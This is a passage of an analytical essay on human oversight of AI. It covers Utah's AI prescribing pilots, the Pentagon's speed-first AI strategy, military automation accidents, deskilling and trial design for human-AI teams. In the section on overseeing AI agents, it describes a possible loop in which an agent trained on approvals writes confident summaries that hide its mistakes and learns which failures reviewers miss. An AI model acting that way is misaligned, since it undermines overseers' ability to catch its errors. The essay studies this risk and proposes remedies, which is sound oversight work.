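An organisation can buy an AI tool without its staff using it. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish between an organisation's choice to buy a tool, an individual's choice to use it regularly, and how often that individual then follows its output. They interviewed 16 people in the United States with experience of AI in journalism, law, medicine, and public health and welfare. Four things shaped whether people used a tool: their professional background, what they thought of the AI, what could happen to them if they used it, and how they expected it to affect others, such as patients or employers.

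The third was largely about blame. A clinician with expensive malpractice insurance did not want instructions from an algorithm unless someone else took on the liability. Judges might worry that a wrong decision made with AI would be used against them in an election. One interviewee pointed out that a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert who predicts that a defendant will reoffend, but not a risk score.

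People were more comfortable using AI where mistakes were easy to see. A public-health worker happily used it for spreadsheet formulas, because a wrong formula doesn't work. Journalists, lawyers and public-sector staff used AI to search large collections of documents. The clinicians said such tools were rarely used for patients' records, although reading those records takes up much of their time. Only two interviewees were from law and six from medicine, so the study is better at suggesting reasons than at showing how common they are.

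Confidence in a technology may only partly determine whether people adopt it, even when they answer to nobody. Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* summarises a June 2026 working paper by Colaiacovo and Koning on 199 startup founders, whose adoption of AI depended as much on their willingness to delegate as on how capable they thought it was.

All this complicates a trial, because if staff leave the flood software closed on a second screen, the city learns nothing about how well they work with it. Staff may also hide their reluctance. In HCAMag's *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over*, Narayandas says that people who feel threatened will smile and appear to go along. He recalls salespeople who refused to enter data into early sales software because it would expose how they won deals.

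### Utah's staged pilot of AI prescribing

On 5 October 2026 an AI system began issuing new prescriptions for acne in Utah. State law normally requires a licensed prescriber. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, together with the agency that regulates the profession, can waive such a rule for one company and one product for up to twelve months, with at most two extensions. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that the state has a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices, and wants to see whether AI can help (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

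Nolla Health sells an acne app for about $5 a month. A patient photographs their face and fills in a medical history, and the software scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. Physician supervision decreases in stages, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Physicians check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. They check those for the next 400 patients weekly, after the software has sent them. After that, they check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

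The pilot must meet performance requirements before it can advance, regardless of how much time has passed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians have to approve every prescription in the first stage, and the software has to agree with physicians at least 95% of the time. The software must also never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to block the case or refer it to a person. A severe adverse event at any stage pauses the automatic route and brings back full review.

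#### What a clean record would prove

If the true rate of serious errors is p and cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, which is approximately 3 divided by n.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
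| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 100 clean cases, the true rate of serious errors is probably below about 3%, and after 500 it is probably below about 0.6%. The real rate could be far lower. But 500 clean cases don't rule out a rate of 0.6%, at which a service with 100,000 patients would make 600 serious errors. If physicians make such errors in one case in a thousand, 500 clean cases can't show that the software is as safe.

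The ceilings also assume that reviewers recognise every serious error and that later patients resemble the early ones. With monthly sampling, the first assumption matters less, but chance plays a larger part. If a fault harms five of a month's 1,000 patients and physicians review a random tenth, they will miss all five about 59% of the time. A complaint from one of the five might then reveal the fault.

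This may be acceptable for acne creams, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop using a cream. For the same reason, a clean record with them would be very little evidence that the approach is safe for riskier drugs. Nolla hopes to expand to a much wider range of medical decisions, and KSL reports that it is exploring birth control. The state's stated policy is to demand more evidence as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. That policy is sensible, but 500 patients with acne would provide little of the evidence it requires.

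Agreement with physicians is easier to measure than serious error because disagreements are common enough to count. Five disagreements in the first 100 cases would just meet the 95% requirement, but the true disagreement rate could still be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the company claims more than 96% agreement in internal tests, and the company's medical adviser told KSL that it had tried the system on more than 10,000 cases. If the percentage refers to those cases, the system disagreed with physicians in up to 400 of them, and the seriousness of those disagreements matters more than their number. Utah requires a higher rate of agreement from Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* gives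 the thresholds as over 98% in the first 250 requests and 99% in the next 1,000.

#### The earlier pilot and the medical board

Utah learned some of this from a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. At first, Doctronic could move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. The state later changed this to 250 within each group of medicines. This is an improvement because some of Utah's pilots cover as many as 200 drugs, and a total of 250 prescriptions would average little more than one per drug.

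About three months into the pilot, the state had received no report of a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where the software and clinicians had disagreed, the company rated the risk as minor-to-moderate or lower. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages. Checking safety first is sensible, but it meant the pilot had not yet shown whether the technology was worth having. To judge that, the state would need to know how many patients got medicine sooner, or got it at all, because of the software.

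In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, and the state refused. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the two responsible directors replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. This addresses the concern about patients at the time, but not whether the software should ever work without that review, which was the reason for having a pilot. The directors also reminded the board that its role is advisory.

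The board's objections still had some effect. The state dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, and Nolla met the board before getting its approval. A physician the board chose now oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions, so someone outside the company and the state's AI office sees the evidence.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

The US Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, took nearly the opposite approach. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

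He reasons that military AI is a race. In his view, commercial models improve so quickly that a force using last year's model gives up an advantage, and whoever learns faster from using AI will adapt faster than the enemy. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made a similar point in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*: "Speed defines victory in the AI era". Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Michael also thinks the department has used too little AI in the past. They see the new policy as changing who holds authority over decisions.

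| | Utah's prescribing pilots | The Pentagon's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Each stage waits for the results of the last | New models in use within 30 days of public release |
| What officials measure | Agreement with physicians, missed hard stops, complaints | Speed of deployment, use, effect on missions |
| What happens to obstacles | Licensing rules lapse for one product, with conditions | A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute |
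| Who is exposed to mistakes | Adults who sign up | Troops, and civilians near a target |

Hegseth believes that the Pentagon is in the last row of the trial example's table, where going without the technology does so much harm that waiting for a trial is worse than a risky commitment. That can be true, for example of a navy that will lose ships to a new kind of drone while it tests a defence. But whether the Pentagon belongs in that row depends on the harm from waiting, the chance of failure and the size of the loss, and the memorandum contains no estimate of any of them. It also applies the same urgency to very different uses. One project puts chatbots in front of three million staff, where a unit can withdraw a poor tool within a day. Another develops AI agents for work that extends to "kill chain execution". A programmer can restore the previous version of that software too, but nobody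 can call back a missile, as the strike on Minab showed seven weeks after the memorandum.

The 30-day rule makes testing harder in another way. If a thorough evaluation takes 90 days, a newer model may replace the one being tested before the results are in. The new model may make fewer mistakes, so keeping the old one isn't automatically the safe choice. The department could automate as many of its tests as possible and run them on every release. Instead, Hegseth listed test and evaluation, along with certification, among the areas in which "blockers" slow down fielding.

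He also wants decisions about future funding to depend mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects missions. The effect on missions is the right thing to measure, but it is much harder to measure than use. Exercises that don't include AI meaningfully also face a budget review. A commander who doubts a tool therefore has a good reason to open it anyway, and the department will count that use in favour of funding the tool.

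### Feedback while the design can still change

Research on accidents strongly supports one part of the memorandum, Hegseth's aim of putting AI in operators' hands and gathering feedback "within days not years". Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces several military disasters to software whose developers heard from operators too late.

The American armed forces have typically bought software by the waterfall method. Officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it near the end. Ding describes three ways this leads to accidents. Screens and controls are confusing because nobody who works under fire helped design them. Developers don't discover how people will use the system. When operators find a danger in testing, it is too late and too expensive to change the design. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributed 70%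 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions to the stage when engineers were still working out the concept.

The Aegis system on the USS Vincennes is his first case. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems, pushed for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He recalled screaming at his boss about it. Without the indicator, the crew had to compare altitudes taken at different times and do the subtraction in their heads. After the disaster, Admiral Crowe asked the navy to consider adding one. Jaffe said that to settle the requirements, the navy read a document and came back for one meeting of a few hours.

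In 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the system running that long. They might have corrected this assumption by talking to a single crew.

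Patriot batteries were also involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. They shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, and locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot then destroyed the battery. These incidents made up a quarter of the system's 12 engagements. The Patriot had already had trouble telling friends from enemies in training, and a Pentagon task force later wrote that it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for decades, gave an example of how known faults go unfixed. An early version of the controls was so sensitive that an insect landing on them could change the settings, but the army issued them to soldiers anyway because it had already spent the money.

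Ding's cases don't prove that the waterfall method raises the accident rate. He studied three American accidents and one American success, the air force's use of software developed in short cycles during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. He did not count the systems that never failed among those contractors built by the waterfall method. Stress and inexperience also mattered on the Vincennes. But he chose accidents that other scholars had used to support rival explanations, and he traced the trouble in each to design choices made years earlier. Contractors have their own reason to keep the method, since they could lose long-standing contracts in a switch to shorter cycles.

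His argument also implies that trials should be used to find faults early enough to repair them. In the flood-detection example, the city could only accept or reject a finished product. Suppose it tests a prototype instead, early enough for the supplier to repair half of the failing designs at a cost of $4 million each. Each repaired design then brings in $6 million instead of nothing, which raises the value of the trial from $6 million to $6.9 million. A trial of the finished product can still prevent a bad purchase, but only if the buyer is willing to write off what it has spent, which the army was not willing to do.

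The Pentagon's plan to collect feedback within days, and its demand for systems built from replaceable parts, should help with faults that operators report. The Patriot's record suggests that fast reporting isn't enough, because pilots already dreaded flying near the batteries and the crews had seen the fault in exercises. Someone also needs the power to hold up the next release until the developer deals with what the operators found. The memorandum lets a board remove delays but doesn't give anyone the power to impose one.

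Before Honolulu fixes the specification of its flood-detection system, it could ask the duty officers to replay the night of 19 March on a rough mock-up. This would cost less than a similar exercise for an army. The officers would soon notice that an alarm at 8:25 p.m. sounds in an office where nobody is on duty.

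## Who is responsible, and whether that person can still judge

If the alarm sounds in an empty office and people drown, someone will have to answer for it, perhaps the manager who drew up the rota, the council that set the budget or the company that sold the system. The software won't be held responsible, which is one reason to keep people in charge even when a machine decides more accurately.

### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

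Answering for a decision means explaining it, facing questions and losing something if the explanation is bad. Software can produce an explanation, but it has no job, money or reputation to lose. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) criticises how people assign blame but accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because holding a machine accountable does little for justice.

People affected by a decision should also be able to contest it. A family ordered out of its home may know that the road out is blocked, and needs to reach someone who can change the order. An evacuation order is also a use of public power. Officials can close roads and tell people to leave their homes because voters elected a government under laws that they can change, but nobody elected the software or its supplier.

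Requiring an officer to approve flood warnings may lead to more deaths if the software judges better alone. Suppose that over twenty years, software acting alone would miss two dangerous floods, while software that needs an officer's approval would miss three. If each missed flood kills four people, requiring approval leads to four more deaths. The victims' families would have preferred a warning to an apology from a lawfully appointed officer.

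A city can keep someone answerable without that drawback by making the emergency manager responsible for choosing the software, setting its threshold and checking its record, much as a hospital is responsible for its ventilators. But one named person has to accept that duty beforehand. Otherwise the council can blame the manager, the manager can blame the supplier, and the supplier can blame the gauges. Helen Nissenbaum, whose work Elish draws on, calls this "the problem of many hands".

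Authority can also remain legitimate after it is delegated. Drivers must obey traffic lights, even though no official approves each change to red. They accept this because a public authority installed the lights and can remove them. In war, the people under attack never elected the authority attacking them, whether a commander or a machine picks the target. Legitimacy there has to rest on the laws of war, and a court can try a commander for breaking them.

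It is harder to preserve people's ability to contest a decision in an emergency. If a machine refuses someone a permit, they can appeal to a person the next month, but a later appeal can't help someone who has drowned in a flood. Residents can argue about the evacuation threshold when the council sets it, but a family whose road is blocked needs help on the night of the flood. The city could sound the sirens at once and have an officer on the phone who can change a route or exempt a house.

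These arguments support human authority over whether to use a machine, on what terms, and what happens when someone objects, but they don't show that a person must approve every decision. Where tests have shown that the machine is better and minutes matter, requiring approval is hard to justify. Some opponents of autonomous weapons hold that a machine should never decide to kill, even if letting it decide would mean fewer deaths. Evidence of accuracy can't refute that view, but people who hold it should be willing to say how many extra deaths they would accept to uphold it.

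The objection about lives also assumes that somebody knows the machine is better. A city can check this for floods by testing the machine on past storms. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) points out that nobody can check AI advice to leaders on whether to go to war afterwards, because nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. If a government handed this decision to AI in order to save lives, it could not show that the change was saving them.

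### The moral crumple zone

Putting a person in charge can also be a way to arrange who gets the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A blocked pipe led to an automatic shutdown, a relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor core. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures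 the accident would have been minor. But the operators had not designed the control room, and the plant's managers had known about the blockages for weeks and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up, which made the wings lose lift, a condition called a stall. When the nose rose far enough, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake by lowering the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus, the manufacturer, knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. But American news reports concentrated on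 the pilots.

The pilots did make the fatal mistake, and Elish says they should have had the knowledge and time to recover. Limited control reduces a person's responsibility without removing it. She also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, so her argument about who gets the blame is no reason to remove the autopilot.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't have seen the fault, and that investigators had months to find it before the story became public. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the story became public immediately. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety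 driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that automatic braking was switched off.

Elish chose these accidents to explain an idea, so they can't show how often people are blamed for a machine's failures. The Pentagon cleared the captain and crew of the Vincennes despite their mistakes. Whether someone is blamed may depend on how powerful their employer is, as well as on the machine.

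### What a person needs in order to be responsible

Blaming someone is fair only if they could have done better. That requires enough time to consider the decision, information that could reveal a mistake, the competence to understand it, and the power to refuse without punishment. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked information. The Air France pilots had some information and about four minutes, but two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. The director who gets a zone number, two buttons and ninety seconds lacks both time and information.

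CNN's sources say the commanders who approved the strike on the school in Minab disregarded warnings about old records. If that is right, it would be misleading to call them a moral crumple zone just because software had prepared the list.

When one of these conditions is missing, responsibility should move to whoever could have supplied it. If a manager gives the duty officer ninety seconds per order, the manager should answer for mistakes that would have taken five minutes to find. This also gives the manager a reason to allow more time. The power to refuse can disappear even when the rules stay the same, for example if superiors count every refusal as a delay. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want organisations to drop output targets that discourage scrutiny, and to choose reviewers who gain nothing from approving.

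### How automation wears down competence

An organisation can give a person time, information and authority, but competence may fade while the machine works well. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why, using factories and aircraft as examples. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Three things then go wrong:

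- **Skills fade.** An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly, but one who has only watched for months may overcorrect and make it swing back and forth. An emergency needs more skill than usual, so the operator is least ready when it matters most.
- **The operator doesn't know the current situation.** People who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly has had no such preparation.
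- **Attention fails.** Even a highly motivated person can't watch a screen on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.

Bainbridge also argued that checking a computer's decisions is "an impossible task" even for an attentive operator. Engineers install the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, so if the two disagree, it isn't clear why anyone should prefer the operator's decision.

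She also warned that the first generation of supervisors had learned by doing the work, and that later generations wouldn't have that experience. She proposed a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, simulator practice. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies. Where a failure takes only seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

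#### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using AI to highlight growths. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was switched on. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

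| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share that found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

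The last column suggests that something else may have changed too. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises detection, but these doctors found slightly fewer growths with AI than they had before it arrived. That difference could be chance. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change.

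A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill from using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
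|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI. But for the experienced doctors, a fall to about 23% is within the margin of error. They also found no more with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning over the two years, which could have hidden a loss.

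Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade after people stop using AI. A duty officer whose software fails during a storm is more like the Polish doctors. The evidence is still thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

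### People who oversee AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Overseeing an agent requires knowledge of the task, attention and a sense of what the agent is doing, and they argue that long use of agents weakens all three in the overseer.

AI agents add a danger that factories in 1983 didn't face. Developers often train AI on people's reactions, including approvals. Suppose an agent that plans flood responses learns from which of its plans officers approve. Tired officers approve short, confident summaries, so the agent produces more of them, which makes its mistakes harder to notice. The officers' approvals then become less reliable, and the next round of training uses them. An agent might also learn which failures officers tend to miss.

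This loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and have not measured it. Their evidence for the loss of skill comes from older automation, the Polish study, programmers' accounts of their own work and experiments with chatbots. None of it comes from testing people before and after months of overseeing agents.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Its answer is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts while the person tries to keep up. It also argues that better-behaved AI probably won't make overseers unnecessary, partly because training on approvals can't correct mistakes that the approvers miss.

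They propose six groups of remedies and recommend combining them:

| Remedy | What it could mean on a flood desk | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The officer writes down an estimate before seeing the software's | Takes time, and users may dislike it |
| Choosing what needs approval | The software groups related actions into one request | Someone has to know which actions are risky |
| Monitoring the reviewers | Managers plant false forecasts and see who catches them | Managers may use the results to judge staff performance |
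| Training | Officers regularly forecast without the software | Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Needs more staff |
| Role design | The reviewer knows the streams and gains nothing from approving | Such people may be scarce |

Nobody has tested these measures together, and Bainbridge had doubts about two similar ideas. She noted that making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An officer could do the same with an estimate. She also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Telling officers that some forecasts in a drill are false might avoid this, since they would blame the drill and not the software.

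After the AI arrived, the doctors in the Polish study still did nearly half of their examinations without it. If their skills really declined, frequent unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it. They may also have needed to learn what they had missed. An officer can do this more easily, by checking a forecast against the stream the next morning.

### Integrators and handlers

Debates about responsibility usually concern the developer and the user. Müller and colleagues draw attention to the people in between, whom they call integrators. Integrators fit an AI system into an organisation's existing databases, procedures and habits. They help specify the system, tell developers how people will use it, check that it works alongside other sources of information, train the users and plan for a shutdown.

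Their work is easy to overlook because a failure tends to look like bad design or user error. Müller and colleagues give an example from 1942, when the Japanese navy kept using the same codeword for the Pacific island of Midway. American codebreakers sent a false message that Midway was short of water, saw the codeword in the Japanese reports that followed, and knew where the attack would come. Better user training could have prevented this.

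The strike on Minab looks partly like a failure of integration. Somebody should have had the job of getting the analyst's note into the targeting database and telling staff that Maven didn't check for stale intelligence. If an organisation assigns that job to a named person, that person is accountable for it.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that soldiers and doctors should at first treat autonomous systems they can't fully understand somewhat like working dogs, and see themselves as handlers. A handler can't explain everything a dog does but still answers for what happens when they work together.

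Wood also distinguishes trust in a machine's performance from moral trust. A drone that reliably destroys vehicles may suit a unit fighting another army but not peacekeepers. A system that holds fire near civilians may score worse on strikes but be morally better. A handler therefore needs to know both how often a system succeeds and when not to use it.

Wood accepts that machines differ from animals in many ways and offers the comparison as a starting point. Two differences seem especially problematic for it. A handler gets to know one dog over years, but an update can change software overnight, and the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of their release. A handler also works with a few animals at a time, whereas Maven helped prepare more than 1,000 strikes in a day. An army that gives soldiers an unfamiliar system and calls them its handlers may still be using them as a moral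 crumple zone.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules discussed here. Its *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Under the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and remain aware of automation bias. For some biometric identification systems, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

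These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems used in areas such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved that date to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

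Article 14 leaves "effectively" largely undefined. It sets no minimum time for a decision and no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. An overseer who is aware of automation bias may still be unable to resist it, and two people who check the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake.

The Act doesn't cover military AI. The main policy for American weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version says autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the department develops and fields them. On a literal reading, the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could waive this review, because a directive, not a statute, requires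 it. The directive is about weapons, so it largely doesn't cover software that only recommends targets to people, as Maven does.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, with no treaty or inspections behind it. It concerns the final decision and doesn't limit the use of AI to detect an attack, estimate the enemy's intentions or draft the options. Under its terms, a president would still be in control if an AI warned of an attack and he had five minutes to choose from a list of options written by a chatbot.

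## What tests must show before a team is relied on

None of these rules establishes how well people decide with AI. To learn that, someone has to test the people and the AI together.

### The 2021 research agenda

The US Air Force's research laboratory asked the National Academies what scientists still needed to find out about human-AI teams. *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), written by a committee of eleven specialists, sets out 57 research objectives over fifteen years. The committee judged that a team will do better than people or AI alone only if people can understand and predict the AI's behaviour, trust it appropriately, decide accurately with its output, and control it in time. It also observed that people tend to assume teams will do better.

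A city could test each of these. Officers could write down what they expect the flood software to forecast for 30 past storms, then compare their guesses with its real output. How often they follow right forecasts and override wrong ones would show whether their trust is appropriate, and their final decisions would show how accurate they are. To test control, the city could time how long an officer takes to cancel a false alarm after it sounds. But officers could predict the software's forecasts and cancel false alarms quickly, and still add nothing if the software already has all the information they have about the storm.

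The committee also warned that people can't act as independent judges of an AI's recommendations, because the recommendations influence their judgement. A city therefore can't test its officers and the software separately and predict from the results how they will perform together. The committee wanted user tests before each software update, and wrote that training can never make up for poor design and testing. It found that the Defense Department had no system for periodically checking whether an AI still suited the conditions it worked in.

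It gave the most urgent objectives one to five years, and that period is nearly over. Cleotilde Gonzalez, a psychologist who sat on the committee, has since helped to review the field. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that much of the evidence that teams outperform their members still comes from laboratories, small deployments and early prototypes.

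### Reasoning, memory and attention

Gonzalez and colleagues describe a team by three functions that its people and AI share. Attention covers what the team notices, memory covers what it knows and who knows it, and reasoning covers how it weighs evidence and values to reach a decision. Governance connects these functions by defining who may make which decisions.

The distinction helps diagnose failures. The Kaukonahua gauge recorded the stream rising while nobody was watching, a failure of attention. The Minab school case was a failure of memory. An analyst had noticed the change years earlier, but the note was in a system that the targeting database couldn't access, so more watchful staff would not necessarily have found it.

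Their framework leads to five design principles, which a city could turn into questions:

| Design principle | Question for a flood desk |
|---|---|
| Define goals and constraints | Do the software and the officers put the same cost on a missed flood? |
| Build shared knowledge | Can an officer trace a forecast to its gauges and see when each last worked? |
| Direct attention and questioning | Does an odd reading reach someone who knows when to challenge the forecast? |
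| Divide roles | Does everyone know who can order, change or cancel an evacuation? |
| Train and evaluate | Do staff practise with the software when it fails, and change their procedures afterwards? |

These five questions are sensible, but the framework sets no thresholds for answering them. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, call it high-level, and neither formal nor prescriptive. A city could answer yes to all five questions and still have officers who make the software's forecasts worse, so it needs a trial to find out whether they do.

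### An adequate trial

The trial has to score people alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a randomised trial of medical diagnosis that shows why testing the AI alone matters. Doctors scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors had failed to use most of what it could offer. Without that third figure, a hospital might have concluded that the model had little to offer. That trial used written cases and a model that is now old, but better models make this comparison more important.

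*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes the same three-way comparison for AI research work, with rules fixed in advance for how people and AI interact. A result applies only to the rules tested, since officers who correct the AI's finished forecast may do worse than officers who make their own first, even with the same software. Such trials are expensive because they need skilled participants and parallel runs, but once the people have been scored, scoring the AI alone adds very little to the cost.

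For the flood desk, testers could take 200 past storms and have each officer work through a random half with the software and the other half without it. No officer should see a storm twice, because they would remember how it ended. The testers would also run the software alone on all 200.

The participants should be the duty officers who will use the system, after they have practised on enough cases with known outcomes to learn how it behaves. If officers will have ninety seconds per alert in a real emergency, they should have the same time in the test, with interruptions such as phone calls. Testers should score decisions by harm, because a missed flood does far more harm than a needless evacuation. They should also report results for each neighbourhood, in case all the gains go to one and the losses to another.

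Testing officers individually isn't enough when a decision passes through several people. The false report about the Chinese ship got past an analyst and the report's first readers before anyone stopped it. During an exercise, testers could slip a chatbot's false inference into an analyst's material and follow it up the chain. They would record whether the analyst's report names the source, who first questions the claim, and how far the preparations have gone by then.

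#### Testing again

Test results also go out of date. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that an AI agent can behave differently after a model update or a change to its instructions, its tools, or what it remembers about its user. Users may not notice these changes.

Nobody can repeat a full trial for every change, least of all under the Pentagon's rule that new models go into use within 30 days. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) suggest three tiers of testing. Developers would test the AI alone often and cheaply, use stand-ins for people, such as other AI systems that imitate users, to improve how it works with users, and bring in real participants when a system approaches deployment. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the stand-ins probably understate bias, fatigue and emotion, so they can't replace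 real people in the last tier. For example, a simulated officer who is as alert at 4 a.m. as at noon would hide the effects of fatigue, one of the problems the city most needs to know about.

The city could rerun its 200 storms automatically after each software update, and retest the officers whenever the forecasts or the screen change noticeably. It should also retest them after some months of use. Having them handle some storms without the software would show whether they are losing skill, as the Polish study of colonoscopy suggested doctors might.

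#### A trial with 100,000 participants

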